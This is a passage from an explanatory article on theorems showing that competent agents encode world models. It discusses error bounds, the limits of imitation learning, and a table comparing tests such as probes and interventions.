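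q(1 − 2p) − (1 − q)

which is above zero when q is greater than 1 / (2(1 − p)). If a perfect agent starts choosing the fast timetable at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.2. The researcher repeats the experiment with the lorry kept in its garage, and this time the switch comes at q = 0.833, so the chance of ice without grit is 0.4. The agent has only ever chosen timetables, but its choices show that gritting halves the chance of ice.

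The third assumption excludes driving, because a car's actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. According to the title of a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), it holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision affects the outcome through the environment.

### Agents that can reach many goals

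The second theorem changes the goal instead of the environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its choices involve no randomness. Each goal it receives is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

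The agent must also be competent. For every goal with a depth of up to n, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. The theorem shows how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. If the goals are long, the error can be small even for an agent that is much less successful than the best agent. With δ = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success, but the error at a depth of 1,001 is still at most 0.071.

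Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating a rare event, such as a child running into the road, as impossible.

The proof again uses a switch between two options. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. The robot's first move commits it to one of two goals, either at most r openings or more than r. For r = 6, the chances of success are 35% and 65%, so the best choice is "more than six". For r = 7, they are 62% and 38%, so the best choice is "at most seven". The switch at seven out of ten indicates that the door opens about 70% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.4 could choose wrongly at r = 7, because 38% is just over six tenths of 62%. At r = 8, the chances are 85% and 15%, so it would have to choose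 correctly. Imperfect competence therefore makes the estimate less precise, but using more pushes improves it.

The theorem does not apply to a short-sighted agent. If every goal has to be met by the very next state, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It will push door A instead of door B whether they open 90% and 60% of the time or 50% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer a useful limit on any of the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

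They also tested the method on agents that the bound doesn't cover. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed some goals completely, which the bound's assumptions rule out. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### How much the theorems establish

A huge table listing the correct first move for every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem. One could recover the probabilities from the table, but the table wouldn't compute or consult them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Li and colleagues would not count the table as having a world model, because their definition requires a simple function that reads the model from the network's internal code. The theorem can therefore establish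 what information a policy contains but not how that information is organized, which Kumar and colleagues' pictures also leave open.

Richens and colleagues argue that using edits to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent responds sensibly to changes in its model. This objection applies if researchers assume that response, but in the Othello and Manhattan experiments they measured it. The response could have been absent, and most of the edits to the shortest-path Manhattan models failed.

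Another dispute is over requiring an agent to be competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level over goals of unlimited depth. The proof covers deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. The 2025 theorem is less vulnerable to this result than it seems, because it sets a maximum depth, allows the agent a memory, and in practice needs only a small set of goals.

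Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time instead, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. This is useful because an agent might model a shop's checkout page accurately and the rest of the website badly. Their error bound is also tighter, at 0.08 compared with 0.23 from the 2025 theorem when P = 0.7, n = 10 and δ = 0.1. However, their certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't discover an unknown one.

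Later proofs drop some of the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows randomness in the agent's choices, if δ is below one half, and needs far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average. If two options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, an agent that falls 5% short of the best success rate chooses the worse one only about 7% of the time, so its choices still clearly show which option is better.

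Nayebi's results are weaker for an agent that can't see the full state. Different hidden environments can produce the same observations, so behaviour may not determine the true dynamics. But the agent must still remember differences that affect what it will observe next. For example, a self-driving car that detected a child running behind a van must remember this, because the van looks the same whether or not a child is behind it.

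The agents in the two DeepMind theorems also need different kinds of knowledge. If a brake lamp and braking always appear in the same time step, an agent can reach every goal without representing which causes the other. It needs to represent this only if it must also cope with changes such as a broken lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

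### Why imitation on one dataset falls short

Neither theorem depends on how the agent learned, so a policy trained by imitation could meet the requirements of both, but a low imitation error doesn't show that it does. The 2024 theorem requires good decisions after many different changes, while one dataset usually reflects one set of conditions. Unlimited recordings can show exactly how often the lamp and the braking occur together, but without further assumptions they can't show which causes the other. A policy that learns the wrong direction still imitates perfectly while the lamp works, but makes mistakes once it breaks.

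The 2025 theorem requires success at goals the tester chooses. A driver's log covers only the driver's own goals, and matching her individual actions doesn't show that a policy can reach even those, as the brake lamp example showed. A policy that succeeds at the demonstrated tasks may still fail at others. The robot model π0.5 did well on LIBERO's original tasks but failed whenever it had to put an object somewhere new. For goals that require a new placement, δ is 1, so the bound no longer limits the error.

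As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. In the two-bit example, the goals never tested whether a pedestrian stood on the pavement. A policy would have to make more distinctions to match recordings of many people pursuing many labelled goals under varied conditions, but testers would still need to give it those goals and let it act.

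Failing to meet the conditions doesn't show that a system lacks a model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may learn a model and still plan badly. A probe might then find the model that their method misses. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the Manhattan random-walk model, although its routes had suggested an incoherent one.

### Choosing a test

Researchers often choose a test based on how much time and computation it takes. Dong and colleagues, for example, could probe a small encoder hundreds of times faster than they could train and test a policy with it. Querying an agent about its goals takes much more computation as the number of goals grows. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. By Nayebi's count, testing them all at a depth of 50 takes on the order of 100,000 goals, and a city street has far more than 20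 states.

| Test | Question | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | How it misleads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation error on recordings | Does the output match the person's? | The code holds something that predicts the action on this data | The outputs differ, for reasons that may have nothing to do with perception | Shortcuts score well, and rare events barely affect the average | Low: needs only recordings |
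| Closed-loop test in familiar scenes | Can the system do the task? | The whole system works in the situations tried | Perception, choice of action or movement is at fault | Predictable scenes allow success with little perception | High: needs a simulator or robot and many attempts |
| Altered-scene test | Does the ability survive a particular change? | The system copes with that change | The system can't cope, though it may perceive the change | Testers may not try the change that matters | High: needs new scenes as well as attempts |
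| Probe | Is the information present? | A probe of this type can recover it | This type of probe can't recover it, but another might | The probe may learn the task itself | Low once true labels exist |
| Intervention | Does the system use the information? | Changing this part of the code can change behaviour | This edit has no effect, but a second copy may exist | The edit may act through an unused route or cause general damage | Moderate: needs access to the internals and careful controls |
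| Similarity measure | Does the code have the same organization as a reference? | The two systems separate these inputs in a similar way | The distances differ, though the information may be the same | Confounded inputs make unlike systems look alike | Low for two networks, high for brain recordings |
| Competence at many goals | Does the policy encode how the environment works? | The tested transitions are recoverable from its choices | Either the model or the planning is poor | The policy may encode a model without using it, and may omit rare events | Very high outside small environments |
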